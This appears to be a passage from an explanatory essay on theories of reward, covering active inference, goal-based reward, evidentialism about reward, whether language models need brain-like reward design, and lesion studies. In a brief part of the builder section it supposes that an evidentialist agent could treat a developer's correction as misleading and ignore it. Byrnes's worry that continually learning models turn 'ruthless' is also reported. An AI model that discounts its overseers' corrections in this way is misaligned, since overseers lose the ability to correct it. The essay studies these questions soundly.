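The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed a theory called active inference, in which the brain has a generative model, a world model that gives a probability to everything the animal might sense. When the animal senses something improbable under the model, it can revise the model or act to change what it senses. A person's model gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, so someone who starts to cool down puts on a coat. The theory needs no separate signal that cold is bad, because being cold is improbable under the model and the person acts to avoid improbable sensations.

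A hungry animal may correctly predict that it will stay hungry, so the theory needs two sets of probabilities, one for what the animal thinks will happen and one for what it prefers. A policy here is a planned course of action. The agent calculates the expected free energy, G, of each policy and picks the lowest:

G = D[Q(o) ‖ P(o)] + expected H[P(o | s)]

Q(o) is the probability of outcome o that the agent predicts under the policy, and P(o) is the probability that encodes its preference for o. The first term, the risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the sum over all outcomes of Q(o) × ln(Q(o)/P(o)). It is zero when Q and P match and grows as the policy leads more often to outcomes that are improbable under P. In the second term, the ambiguity, s is the hidden state of the world and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the outcome would be even if the agent knew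 s.

Suppose a bird can visit one of two bushes, and its model assigns a preference of 0.8 to finding berries and 0.2 to finding none. The familiar bush has ripe berries on 70% of visits, at random. The unfamiliar bush either always has berries or never does, and the bird thinks there is a 60% chance that it always does.

| | Familiar bush | Unfamiliar bush |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028 | 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 |
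| Ambiguity | 0.611 | 0 |
| G | 0.639 | 0.105 |

The bird goes to the unfamiliar bush, although it is less likely to find berries there. The familiar bush has high ambiguity because the outcome of each visit is random even for a bird that knows the bush well. After one visit to the unfamiliar bush, the bird knows what kind of bush it is.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to compare with reward maximization:

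G = −(expected reward) − (expected information gain), where the reward for an outcome is ln P(o)

Berries are then worth −0.22 and no berries −1.61. The expected reward is −0.64 at the familiar bush and −0.78 at the unfamiliar one, but the unfamiliar bush also provides 0.67 units of information about the hidden state, while the familiar one provides none. An active inference agent chooses exactly as a reward maximizer would if all policies are equally informative or if its preferences are strong enough. With a preference for berries of 0.9999 instead of 0.8, G is 2.76 for the familiar bush and 3.01 for the unfamiliar one, so the bird chooses the familiar bush, where berries are more likely.

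A reward maximizer also explores if the information can help it get more reward later. With two visits left, a bird that tries the unfamiliar bush first and then goes wherever its chances are better finds berries 1.48 times on average, compared with 1.4 times if it stays with the familiar bush. The two kinds of agent differ on the last visit, when only the active inference bird still gives up likely berries for information it cannot use. They also differ because D measures how closely the expected outcomes match the preferred ones. With a preference of 0.8, an unfamiliar bush that has an 80% chance of being the good kind gets a G of 0, while a bush that the bird knows to be always full gets 0.22. The active inference bird therefore prefers the unfamiliar bush, whereas a reward maximizer that likes berries would choose the full one. A designer can remove this oddity by making the preference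 more extreme, but this also makes the bird less curious.

Critics have long asked why an animal built to avoid surprise does not stay in a dark, quiet room where nothing happens. Friston and colleagues answer that evolution has built in the expectation of being warm and fed, so starving in the dark is highly improbable under the animal's model. This is most of what a defender of inborn reward claims, since P(o), the probability the model assigns to each observation, now specifies what the animal seeks, as a reward function would. An animal could instead learn its preferences from what it usually experiences, but one raised hungry would then come to prefer hunger.

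Active inference also faces the problem that led Byrnes to propose a scorecard: evolution can build in a preferred temperature but has no direct way to build in a preferred amount of debt. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where the brain keeps its inborn preferences, whether in the model that also predicts the world or in separate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### Reward as progress toward a goal

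In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield keep the word "reward" but reverse its relation to goals. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A program that learns a video game receives the change in score directly, through an input reserved for reward, while a person playing the same game only sees a number on a screen. There are no points in nature either. An apple provides a taste, which the animal has to evaluate itself. They accept that evolution may have built in that evaluation for hunger and fatigue, but they doubt that this explains why a committed vegetarian places no value on a hamburger.

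Their proposal borrows from a model of hunger and thirst by Keramati and Gutkin. The agent represents its current state and a desired state, called a setpoint, along several dimensions. Reward is the amount by which an action shortens the distance between them:

R = distance before − distance after

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. Its straight-line distance from its setpoint is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. One unit of water reduces that to 2.24, a reward of 0.93, while one unit of food reduces it to 3, a reward of 0.16. An animal 3 units short of both would get a reward of 1.41 from one unit of each and 1.08 from two units of food, so it would prefer the mixture.

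Hunger also scaled the reward in the green cake example, so an inborn reward function can account for dependence on bodily need equally well. The more distinctive claim is that people form new setpoints during their lives, for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status. For example, a high school student who decides to become a lawyer can then work out that she should get into law school, study for her exams and perhaps skip a party, without having to compare the total reward of every possible future. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly et al., 2014) similarly argues that reasoning backward from a goal takes less computation than working forward through all the available actions.

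The evidence is suggestive. Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days, though economists dispute this finding. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the imbalance between the two, and activity in another tracked how far each choice corrected it. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people seek it unprompted. Other findings count against the theory. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and they will drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield conclude that liking alone drives some behavior.

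The theory's largest gap is where the setpoints come from. If reward is progress toward a goal, it is circular to say that people choose goals for the reward. Juechems and Summerfield treat the setpoints for food and water as innate. They suggest that later goals arise as means to earlier ones or come from friends and advertising, but admit that nobody knows how this process works.

The reply from inborn preferences succeeds for the first goals, because the theory's own proponents concede it, but it is less complete for later ones. *On the origin of the reward function* distinguishes inborn incentives from acquired ones, which start out neutral and become ends in themselves. A neutral thing can acquire value when it repeatedly comes with something already rewarding, or when a person works out what someone else is pursuing and adopts the same aim. Instruction may be another route. The set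 of inborn incentives could also be broad, since *Cultural Incentive Learning* includes social and intellectual motives along with food, water, sex and pain.

Used strictly, these terms would place most acquired incentives, such as the pleasant sound of a coffee machine, in the critic. An incentive added to the reward function would persist even if no inborn reward supported it. An ambition to become a lawyer can last for decades, but it also brings money and respect along the way, so its persistence doesn't show whether it has become part of the reward function.

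### Experiments that turned images into rewards

On the goal-based view, anything can act as a reward once a person adopts it as a goal. *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2020) tested this with abstract fractal images. Participants learned by trial and error which choices led to success while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For part of the task, the feedback was ordinary points. In the rest, participants saw two new images before each choice and learned which one was the goal. After choosing, they saw one of the two as the result. Each image was used for only one choice, so it could not gain value by repeatedly appearing with something pleasant.

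People still learned from the images, which produced reward-like signals in dopamine circuits. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active while the person took in the goal. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, attributes the effect to interaction between the prefrontal cortex and reward circuits below the cortex. In one part of the striatum, however, the prediction errors that followed goal images fell short of statistical significance.

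Later studies from the same research group measured the drawbacks of this flexibility. In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), participants had to find which of three keys went with each of six pictures, seeing each picture 13 or 14 times. The correct key produced either "+1" or a goal image. In *When 0 is good* (2025), Pan, Molinaro and Collins used a similar task but sometimes told participants that "+0" was the goal, which contradicts their lifelong experience of scoring points. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

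| Study | Participants | Unusual goal | Accuracy with that goal | Accuracy with "+1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molinaro and Collins, first experiment | 90 | A new image on every trial | 65% | 79% |
| Molinaro and Collins, second experiment | 93 | The same image throughout | 76% | 79% |
| Pan and colleagues | 90 | "+0" | 77% | 83% |

The 14-point gap in the first row is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations of the differences between individuals' two scores, while the 3-point gap in the second is modest, about 0.4. Much of the larger gap therefore came from having to take in a new goal each time. In the second experiment, participants also came to like the goal image. They rated it only 0.05 higher than the other image on a five-point scale before the instructions, but 0.65 higher by the end. They still found points slightly more rewarding, at 3.60 compared with 3.41.

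In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025), 54 participants learned steadily worse as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four, although only one mattered on any trial. Another 51 participants learned from simple geometric figures. They did about 0.46 standard deviations better when one feature identified every goal (for example, all the goal figures were filled in) than when they had to consider shape, color and fill together. Both conditions repeated each figure equally often. Molinaro and Collins infer that people reduce a set of goals to a simple rule, store it in long-term memory and then apply it automatically. If so, a person can build something much like a new reward function in minutes.

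The participants' behavior alone doesn't show that they learned from reward. When Pan and colleagues fitted models to their choices, the best model combined working memory with a habit-like process that strengthens a response each time the person makes it, whatever the result. It fit the choices better than models with a reward learner for both "+1" and "+0". People may have just remembered which key was right, so the brain scans are the main evidence that goal images engage reward circuits.

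Brain signals that look like reward can reflect a goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick sometimes the best option in a set and sometimes the worst. In most earlier experiments the most rewarding option had also been the correct answer, so researchers could not separate the effects of reward and goal. When this study separated them, choices and brain activity depended mainly on how well an option fitted the goal. But the researchers also found distinct signals of expected reward.

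Inborn drives can explain all these results. Participants arrived wanting to do well, and perhaps wanting the researchers' approval. In Byrnes's model, the thought "that is the goal image, so I got it right" would therefore already have a positive valence, even if they had never seen the image before. The experiments do rule out a simpler account, in which new rewards arise only through repeated pairing with old ones. To challenge the inborn account, researchers would have to find a goal that people kept pursuing even though no inborn drive, including social drives, favored it. This would be very hard to test in adults, because they come to the experiment with motives they have developed over a lifetime.

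### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, rejects both the inborn account and the goal-based one. In a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reward provides the signal that updates the agent's values and also defines what the agent is trying to maximize. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in people does both. Signals from sugar and pain are simple enough to update values. But if they also defined the aim, science and love would only be means to more signals, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggered them. Adopted goals, such as proving a theorem, are better candidates for an aim, but people have to learn them, and that learning would need an aim of its own.

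De Font-Reaulx's proposed solution is that inborn reward signals provide evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", and the mind tries to maximize that quantity rather than the signal. He compares this to judging distance by sight. Light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is of the tree's distance, not of the light. Other information can correct either kind of estimate. A person who wants a donut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less without taking a bite.

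In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ fixes the basic value of every action and result. The agent starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them by Bayes's rule as signals arrive. In an invented example, an agent gives a new food a 50% chance of being good. Good foods produce a pleasant signal 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. After one pleasant signal, the probability that the food is good rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If the agent knows that an electrode in its own head produced the signal, the signal was equally likely either way and the probability stays at 50%. The agent would gain nothing by pressing a button to activate the electrode, because the signal is only evidence of value.

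The agent doesn't need to calculate with Bayes's rule. Ordinary temporal-difference learning also arrives at the right values in simple settings, provided the signal is correct on average. If θ favors healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the learner never learns the right values. This exception is important because human signals are often wrong in this way. The theory is also harder to test because an agent with accurate signals behaves like a standard reinforcement learner.

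Even where the two accounts differ, the standard one can often explain the same behavior. For example, both can explain why a person refuses an addictive drug. Byrnes attributes the refusal to the learned critic, while De Font-Reaulx would say that the person regards the drug's pleasure as misleading.

The argument that something must be inborn is strong here. De Font-Reaulx accepts that the signals are innate, but an agent also needs a starting idea of what they are evidence for, and it cannot learn this from the signals alone. A creature that treated pain as evidence of high value would update just as consistently as one that treated it as evidence of low value. Basic value also need not exist outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose behavior makes sense even if nothing is holy. In that case, only Kurt's own makeup can determine what his signals indicate.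 Such an agent therefore needs more inborn structure than a signal, but it doesn't follow that the signal is what the agent wants, which is the claim De Font-Reaulx set out to deny.

### What a builder could point to

If a builder can reverse what an agent pursues by editing one part, that part can reasonably be called the reward function. An example in Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* suggests this practical test. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, learns to win if it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and learns to lose if the two numbers are swapped.

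An active inference agent passes this test. The builder can point to P(o), and swapping 0.8 and 0.2 would make the bird prefer bare branches. Choosing what to write in P(o) is as hard as choosing LeCun's intrinsic cost. One practical difference is that curiosity comes from the formula, so the builder doesn't have to add it as a separate drive.

How much control a builder has over the goals of an agent of the kind Juechems and Summerfield describe depends on where those goals come from. If a robot has fixed setpoints for battery charge and temperature, the builder can read and edit the list of its goals. If the robot also sets goals for itself, the list includes only the goals it is pursuing now. The builder would then need to control the process that adds new goals, and no one has worked out that process well enough to program it.

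An agent built on de Font-Reaulx's theory would have a part that generates reward signals, but swapping that part's outputs would not reliably reverse the agent's aims. An agent that noticed the change could treat the new signals as misleading and keep its aims. Those aims depend on the possible values of θ, the probabilities the agent initially gives them, and its assumptions about how signals relate to θ. The builder would have to get all three right in advance, because the reasoning that lets the agent ignore an electrode would also let it ignore a developer's correction.

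## The case that language models make the design unnecessary

Even the theories without a separate reward module build some standard of good and bad into the agent before it learns anything, such as a set of preferred outcomes or a list of setpoints. A large language model starts with no such standard. Its developers train a network to predict text that people wrote, adjust its behavior with further training, and then stop training it. If models made this way can learn to do everything people can, nobody needs to understand the hypothalamus to build AGI.

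The case starts from the claim that a network has to learn a lot about the world to predict text well. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the training text, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a story reads "Maria read the letter, tore it in half and left the room. She was", and the next word is "furious". A network that has learned only which words often follow "was" might give "furious" a probability of 0.01, for an error of 4.6. One that has learned that people tear up letters that anger them might give it 0.4, for an error of 0.9. Training reduces such errors over an enormous amount of text, about chemistry and contract law as well as people. The network therefore learns a broad world model that includes what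 people want and how they act on it.

Training on text also avoids the central difficulty in Byrnes's account, how to link an inborn drive to a learned concept such as debt. A developer can write the word "debt" in an instruction, and the trained network will connect it to what it has learned about debt. Developers can also use ordinary language to state goals that evolution had to approximate with crude detectors for faces or sweetness.

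### The training stages

In the first stage, pretraining, the model is trained to predict text. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), Byrnes puts the amount of data at "tens of thousands of lifetimes". The pretrained network can continue almost any text in the style of almost any writer, but it has no fixed character or goal.

Next, developers train the network on examples of good answers and on scores from a reward model. Some also write principles and have a second language model score the network's answers against them. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that pretraining supplies potential behaviors and this later training selects among them.

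In a third stage, the model practices on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. In a simple version, it might attempt a programming task eight times and pass the tests twice. Each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below it. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failures less likely, including any sensible steps in them, because this method has no critic to judge each step separately. In the interview with Patel, Marblestone called it "a really dumb form of RL" by the standards of ten years ago and was surprised that it works.

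| Stage | What the network learns from | Closest part of the brain account |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in existing text | The cortex building a world model |
| Examples and scored answers | Judgments by people or another model | Reward from the steering subsystem, though it comes from outside and lasts only for a time |
| Practice on checkable tasks | Whether the attempt succeeded | The same, with no critic in the simple version |
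| Ordinary use | Nothing, because the weights no longer change | None, since a person's reward system and cortex keep working for life |

The sharpest difference is in the last row. In Byrnes's model, a thought ends unless the steering subsystem approves it. A language model receives no reward while it works, yet it can pursue a task for hours. Liron, the interviewer, had expected any capable agent to be hard to stop, and was struck that the coding agent Claude Code works for a while, finishes and waits for the next command. Byrnes's view of imitation suggests that a language model can work without reward because the people who wrote its training text had already done the evaluating. Even so, an agent apparently doesn't need its own evaluator running all the time to get things done.

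### What the models could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. Growth had not yet slowed as of the November figure.

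The most striking single result is in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account, Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier, smaller surprise came in March, when the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (Willison, 2026).

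Language models are also speeding up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and his co-authors now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring an AI that a company would choose to rely on over the best human researchers.

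In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that companies have no reason to take a risk on a new kind of AI while larger language models keep giving better results. If progress stalled, they would try the existing alternatives and continue from there. He also estimates how long a breakthrough as big as the language model might take, using the rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the type of network behind these models, is nine years old, so the chance of still waiting after s more years is 9/(9 + s). That gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years and 50% within nine. One interval is very little data, but the estimate shows that needing a new design wouldn't by itself put AGI far off.

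### The simpler design Byrnes expects

Byrnes thinks there is a much better kind of AI that nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The genome that specifies it is small, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet people with this brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Each copy of an AI with this core would be able to learn industrial design or how to operate an unfamiliar robot, as a person does, without anyone adapting it to the job.

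Based on this picture, he guesses that a human-level system could learn from scratch on roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. He also expects that once the new design does anything impressive, it will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to far surpass it.

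The cortex shows that a learning system can do these things, but it doesn't show that success depends on one idea. A brain could combine twenty separate mechanisms, each of which made some ancestor slightly more capable, and engineers might need years to find them all. The figures for computing and labor are Byrnes's guesses, and no brain-like system has come close enough to general intelligence to test them.

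One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, questioned the focus on the cortex. The reader thought the obvious gap in language models was that they had nothing like the areas below the cortex, so AGI would probably be a language model with extra parts "stapled" on. If so, Byrnes is right that something brain-like is missing but wrong that language models are a detour.

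Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had already found the better design. He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize, and that its proof might still be simple. He was right that valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but someone has since used a language model to make the discovery he gave as an example. He had also grouped language models with ordinary research aids such as programming tools, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

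### Imitation and its ceiling

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes calls pretraining "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". The network is trained to predict the next token, and when it is used, it outputs the token it predicts. Nothing in biology works this way. A child who hears a word has to work out which mouth movements will reproduce the sound, and has to want to say it. When people hear something they don't understand, they usually ask what it means instead of repeating it in similar situations.

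Byrnes infers that language models quickly become capable but naturally plateau at existing human knowledge. He contrasts them with the deaf children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language, a full grammatical language, without having learned one. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not part of existing human knowledge, so the ceiling can't apply to everything a language model does. Byrnes had already narrowed his claim by early 2026. In the interview with Liron, he stopped saying that language models would "plateau", because chess engines also keep improving at chess without becoming generally intelligent. He conceded that language models are more powerful than he would have guessed beforehand, if forced to. He still expects them to do worse the further they get from their training data, such as when they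 work with a strange programming language that someone has developed privately for a year.

He also counts a wide range of problems as similar to the training data. Olympiad problems are supposed to be original, but tens of thousands of them are public, and a model that has studied the solutions can work through nearly any new one. Liron objected that all proofs use the same few rules of inference, so a standard of similarity this loose might cover all of mathematics. His objection is stronger now, because if a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859 counts as similar to what they had already written, then limiting models to similar problems excludes very little that an employer would pay for.

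A more defensible version of the argument is that imitation alone can improve language models only up to a limit, and that reinforcement learning has taken them past it on problems where a computer can check the answer. This fits the 2026 results well, but it also means that language models can go beyond human knowledge without a brain-like design, at least in some fields.

### Learning that lasts

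Continual learning is the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, a language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Developers can give it notes or a database to consult, or let it keep more text in its context window, which holds everything it can read during a task.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that notes preserve information but can't replace learning new ways of thinking. A 35-year-old expert has spent 20 years on that learning, so no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the expert's work. Byrnes also imagines sealing a group of geniuses in a data center for the equivalent of 100 years, during which they would develop whole new sciences. He doesn't think language models with fixed weights could do the same, although they might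 match the geniuses over a single minute.

Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking it questions that the books don't directly answer. He predicts that it would fail. A transformer computes each new token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If none of this is in the weights, the model has to work it all out again in every pass, and it may run out of layers. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so the same page is easier for her a month later.

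A commenter replied that the model can write down what it has worked out. The last layer's result becomes text, which the first layers read on the next pass, so the reasoning can continue far longer than one pass allows. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more textbook material, and that the textbooks presumably contained good explanations already. The commenter thought reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to try another explanation when one failed. However, he agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test.

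Nobody had run that test when Byrnes wrote in March, so the best evidence is indirect. A commenter argued that eight-hour software tasks involve some learning, such as finding one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that this wasn't learning, because someone who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years of reading day and night, could do the tasks by recombining what they already knew. He could say the same of 27-hour tasks, and he might well be right, but this explanation fits tasks of any length, so nobody can use it to predict when language models will stop improving.

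The Riemann proof is harder to explain by recombination alone, because a new proof of that size depends on intermediate results that were in no training text, and later steps have to build on them. But Lean stores each result and checks each use of it, so the model may not have needed to keep track of the whole proof at once, and Alpöge supplied much of the early direction. The proof shows that a model with good external tools can build extensively on new results. In the sealed data center, a model would have no one like Alpöge to direct it and would have to invent its own subjects.

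Developers could also change the weights while a model is in use. A commenter cited work from the company Sakana in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as continual learning, which in his sense would have to let a model keep building new ideas on earlier ones. He argues only that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it, and he leaves open whether some other method of updating the weights could work.

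### Companies and other open-ended work

As a test of general ability, Byrnes asks whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human intervention. In January 2026 he wrote that language models fell "wildly, comically short". METR's figures are consistent with this, because a horizon of 27 hours is about three and a half working days and applies to separate tasks that people have chosen and defined for the model.

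The test has weaknesses as a measure of the underlying design. Almost no individual could pass it, although Byrnes says groups do. It takes years to run, and an AI might fail because a bank refused to deal with it. Liron made a similar complaint about people who demand that an AI invent general relativity, since an AI could fail that test and still rank just below Einstein and above nearly everyone else. Byrnes replied that even packing groceries involves lasting learning on the job, because someone who does it for long enough develops a feel for what goes where.

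Other evidence from 2026 does show that models are weaker at work without clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tasks. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and her co-authors do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

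Results from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks that models can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google with the lengths implied by their benchmark scores on METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

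Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this gap, because it works best when a computer can score an attempt quickly. A brain-like agent would face the same difficulty, because its designers would still have to write a reward function for choosing a good research question. People's drives for curiosity and approval help them choose, in ways nobody yet knows how to program. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they don't treat the gap as a reason to copy the brain. They think the pace of change in people and organizations will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will.

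### How much data a learner needs

People become competent with far less data than language models use. When Patel asked how the brain manages this, Marblestone said he didn't know, but he suspected that the brain's many specific training signals were responsible. He also suggested that each area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model mainly learns to predict what comes next. Only the first explanation would favor an elaborate inborn reward system. If the second is right, the world model needs a better training method, which developers could try without adding inborn drives.

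A developer trains a model once and can then run millions of copies, while every child has to start again. Patel similarly argued that it makes sense to build more into a mind that can be copied. A model's need for a great deal of data therefore matters little in subjects with plenty of text but more in a new science, a company's private way of working or a skill that nobody has recorded. According to Byrnes, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialized data and practice environments, which suggests that they have not solved this problem.

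### Learning to drive

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates the difference with driving. A person with an ordinary brain, whose design is 100,000 years older than the car, needs minimal instruction and a week of practice to learn to drive, while teaching an AI to do it took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. LeCun makes the same point with his example of the teenage driver.

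As with the teenager, the week of practice comes after years of childhood learning. One commenter noted that engineers have also spent over a century redesigning vehicles, signs and road rules to suit human eyes and reactions. Many early motorists were adults with ordinary brains, yet they drove in ways that would now force a self-driving project to start over. Another commenter also cited the evolution of human vision and movement, and concluded that better reward functions explain little of the gap.

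Byrnes can accept the objection about years of childhood learning, because his account says that people learn a general world model and then apply it to new tasks. The one about the redesign of roads is a bigger problem for him, because it makes driving a poor example of a task that nobody prepared the learner for. The one about evolution is the most serious, because a visual cortex that was already trained at birth would contradict his claim that it learns from scratch.

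The two figures also measure different things. The $5 billion paid for the first machine that could drive, including the research into how to build it, while the week is how long one more person needs to learn. A company can copy a finished driving program to another car almost for free. Those 15 years also didn't test today's language models. The comparison is still good evidence that people transfer what they know to a new physical skill far better than earlier AI did, but it doesn't show that inborn drives are the reason.

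### Whether reinforcement learning is closing the gap

As reinforcement learning takes up more of language model training, the two designs may converge. A commenter on Byrnes's essay thought the descendants of language models would share several features with brain-like systems. The commenter considered this mostly bad news, because agents that keep learning from reward are harder to make safe.

The resemblance is still partial, because a language model learns most of its world model before it is trained with rewards, while an animal does both kinds of learning together throughout its life. What the animal wants affects where it looks and therefore what it learns to predict. Developers could make language models more like animals by adding a critic and continuing to train the model while it works. Liron suggested a simple version, in which a supervising program takes notes on the model's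 work and starts another training run every few days.

Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in an open-ended way, but says they would become "less friendly and more ruthless" if someone made it work. If he is right about this, language models might make it unnecessary to copy the brain's learning algorithm but still leave their developers with the problem he cares most about, deciding what to reward.

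### Results that would count for each side

A model that passed the linear algebra test, by learning the subject from its context window and then extending it, would refute Byrnes's main claim about lasting learning. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the commenter who defended language models already expects current ones to fail and thinks larger ones may succeed. A more practical test would be to give a model and a person the same unfamiliar job for a year, without retraining the model, and see whether the model kept improving as the person did.

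Performance on open-ended tasks would be a second test. If models began to design evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use, and to complete long projects inside companies about as reliably as their benchmark scores imply, the case for a different design would be much weaker. If performance on these open-ended tasks did not improve for several years while scores on checkable tasks kept rising, language models would look more like Byrnes's chess engines, though that alone would not show that the missing part was an inborn reward system.

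Supporters of the brain-like design need a positive result of their own. The strongest would be an agent that learned from scratch with modest computing power and then did valuable intellectual work that language models could not do. A group of such agents that invented a grammatical language without having seen one would also be impressive. Byrnes expects no such result until the design is within about two years of superintelligence, and perhaps much less, because he thinks it will look far less useful than a language model before then. His forecast therefore makes the lack of success so far weak evidence against him, but it also leaves investors and governments very little to check in advance.

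## Where reward is computed in mammals and birds

Biologists can test whether animals evaluate outcomes with inborn circuits below the cortex, even if engineers can build AGI without copying the brain. The tests have to separate the current reward, r, from the forecasts of future reward, V, in the formula for the prediction error, d = r + γV(next) − V(now). Byrnes expects learned parts of the brain to supply the V terms, because those are forecasts. Evidence that the cortex, or the pallium in birds, also produces r would count against his view.

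### Stimulating the brain and removing the cortex

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that sent a brief current through its electrode. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, pressed hundreds of times an hour, and one pressed more than 7,000 times in 12 hours. When Olds and Milner switched off the current, the rats soon stopped pressing. Later researchers got some of the strongest effects by stimulating a bundle of fibers that runs through the hypothalamus.

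Electrical current at some sites in the brain can reward an animal as food does. But the current also excites fibers that only pass by the electrode, so this effect doesn't show where the reward signal begins. Rats will also press a lever for current in the medial prefrontal cortex. The cortex may have its own reward signal, or the current there may reach the same circuits below the cortex.

Removing the cortex is a more direct test. In 1892 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz described a dog that had lived for 18 months without most of its cerebral hemispheres. It still ate but refused meat soaked in bitter quinine. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren disconnected rats' brainstems from everything above them. These rats still licked and swallowed when sugar solution touched their tongues, and gaped at quinine.

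Some learning and some social drives also survive the loss of the cortex. In the 1970s, Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed the cortex and most of the rest of the forebrain above the thalamus in rats. The rats could still learn simple movements when rewarded with electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues removed the cortex of newborn rats. These rats still played as juveniles, though they pinned each other less often than intact rats did.

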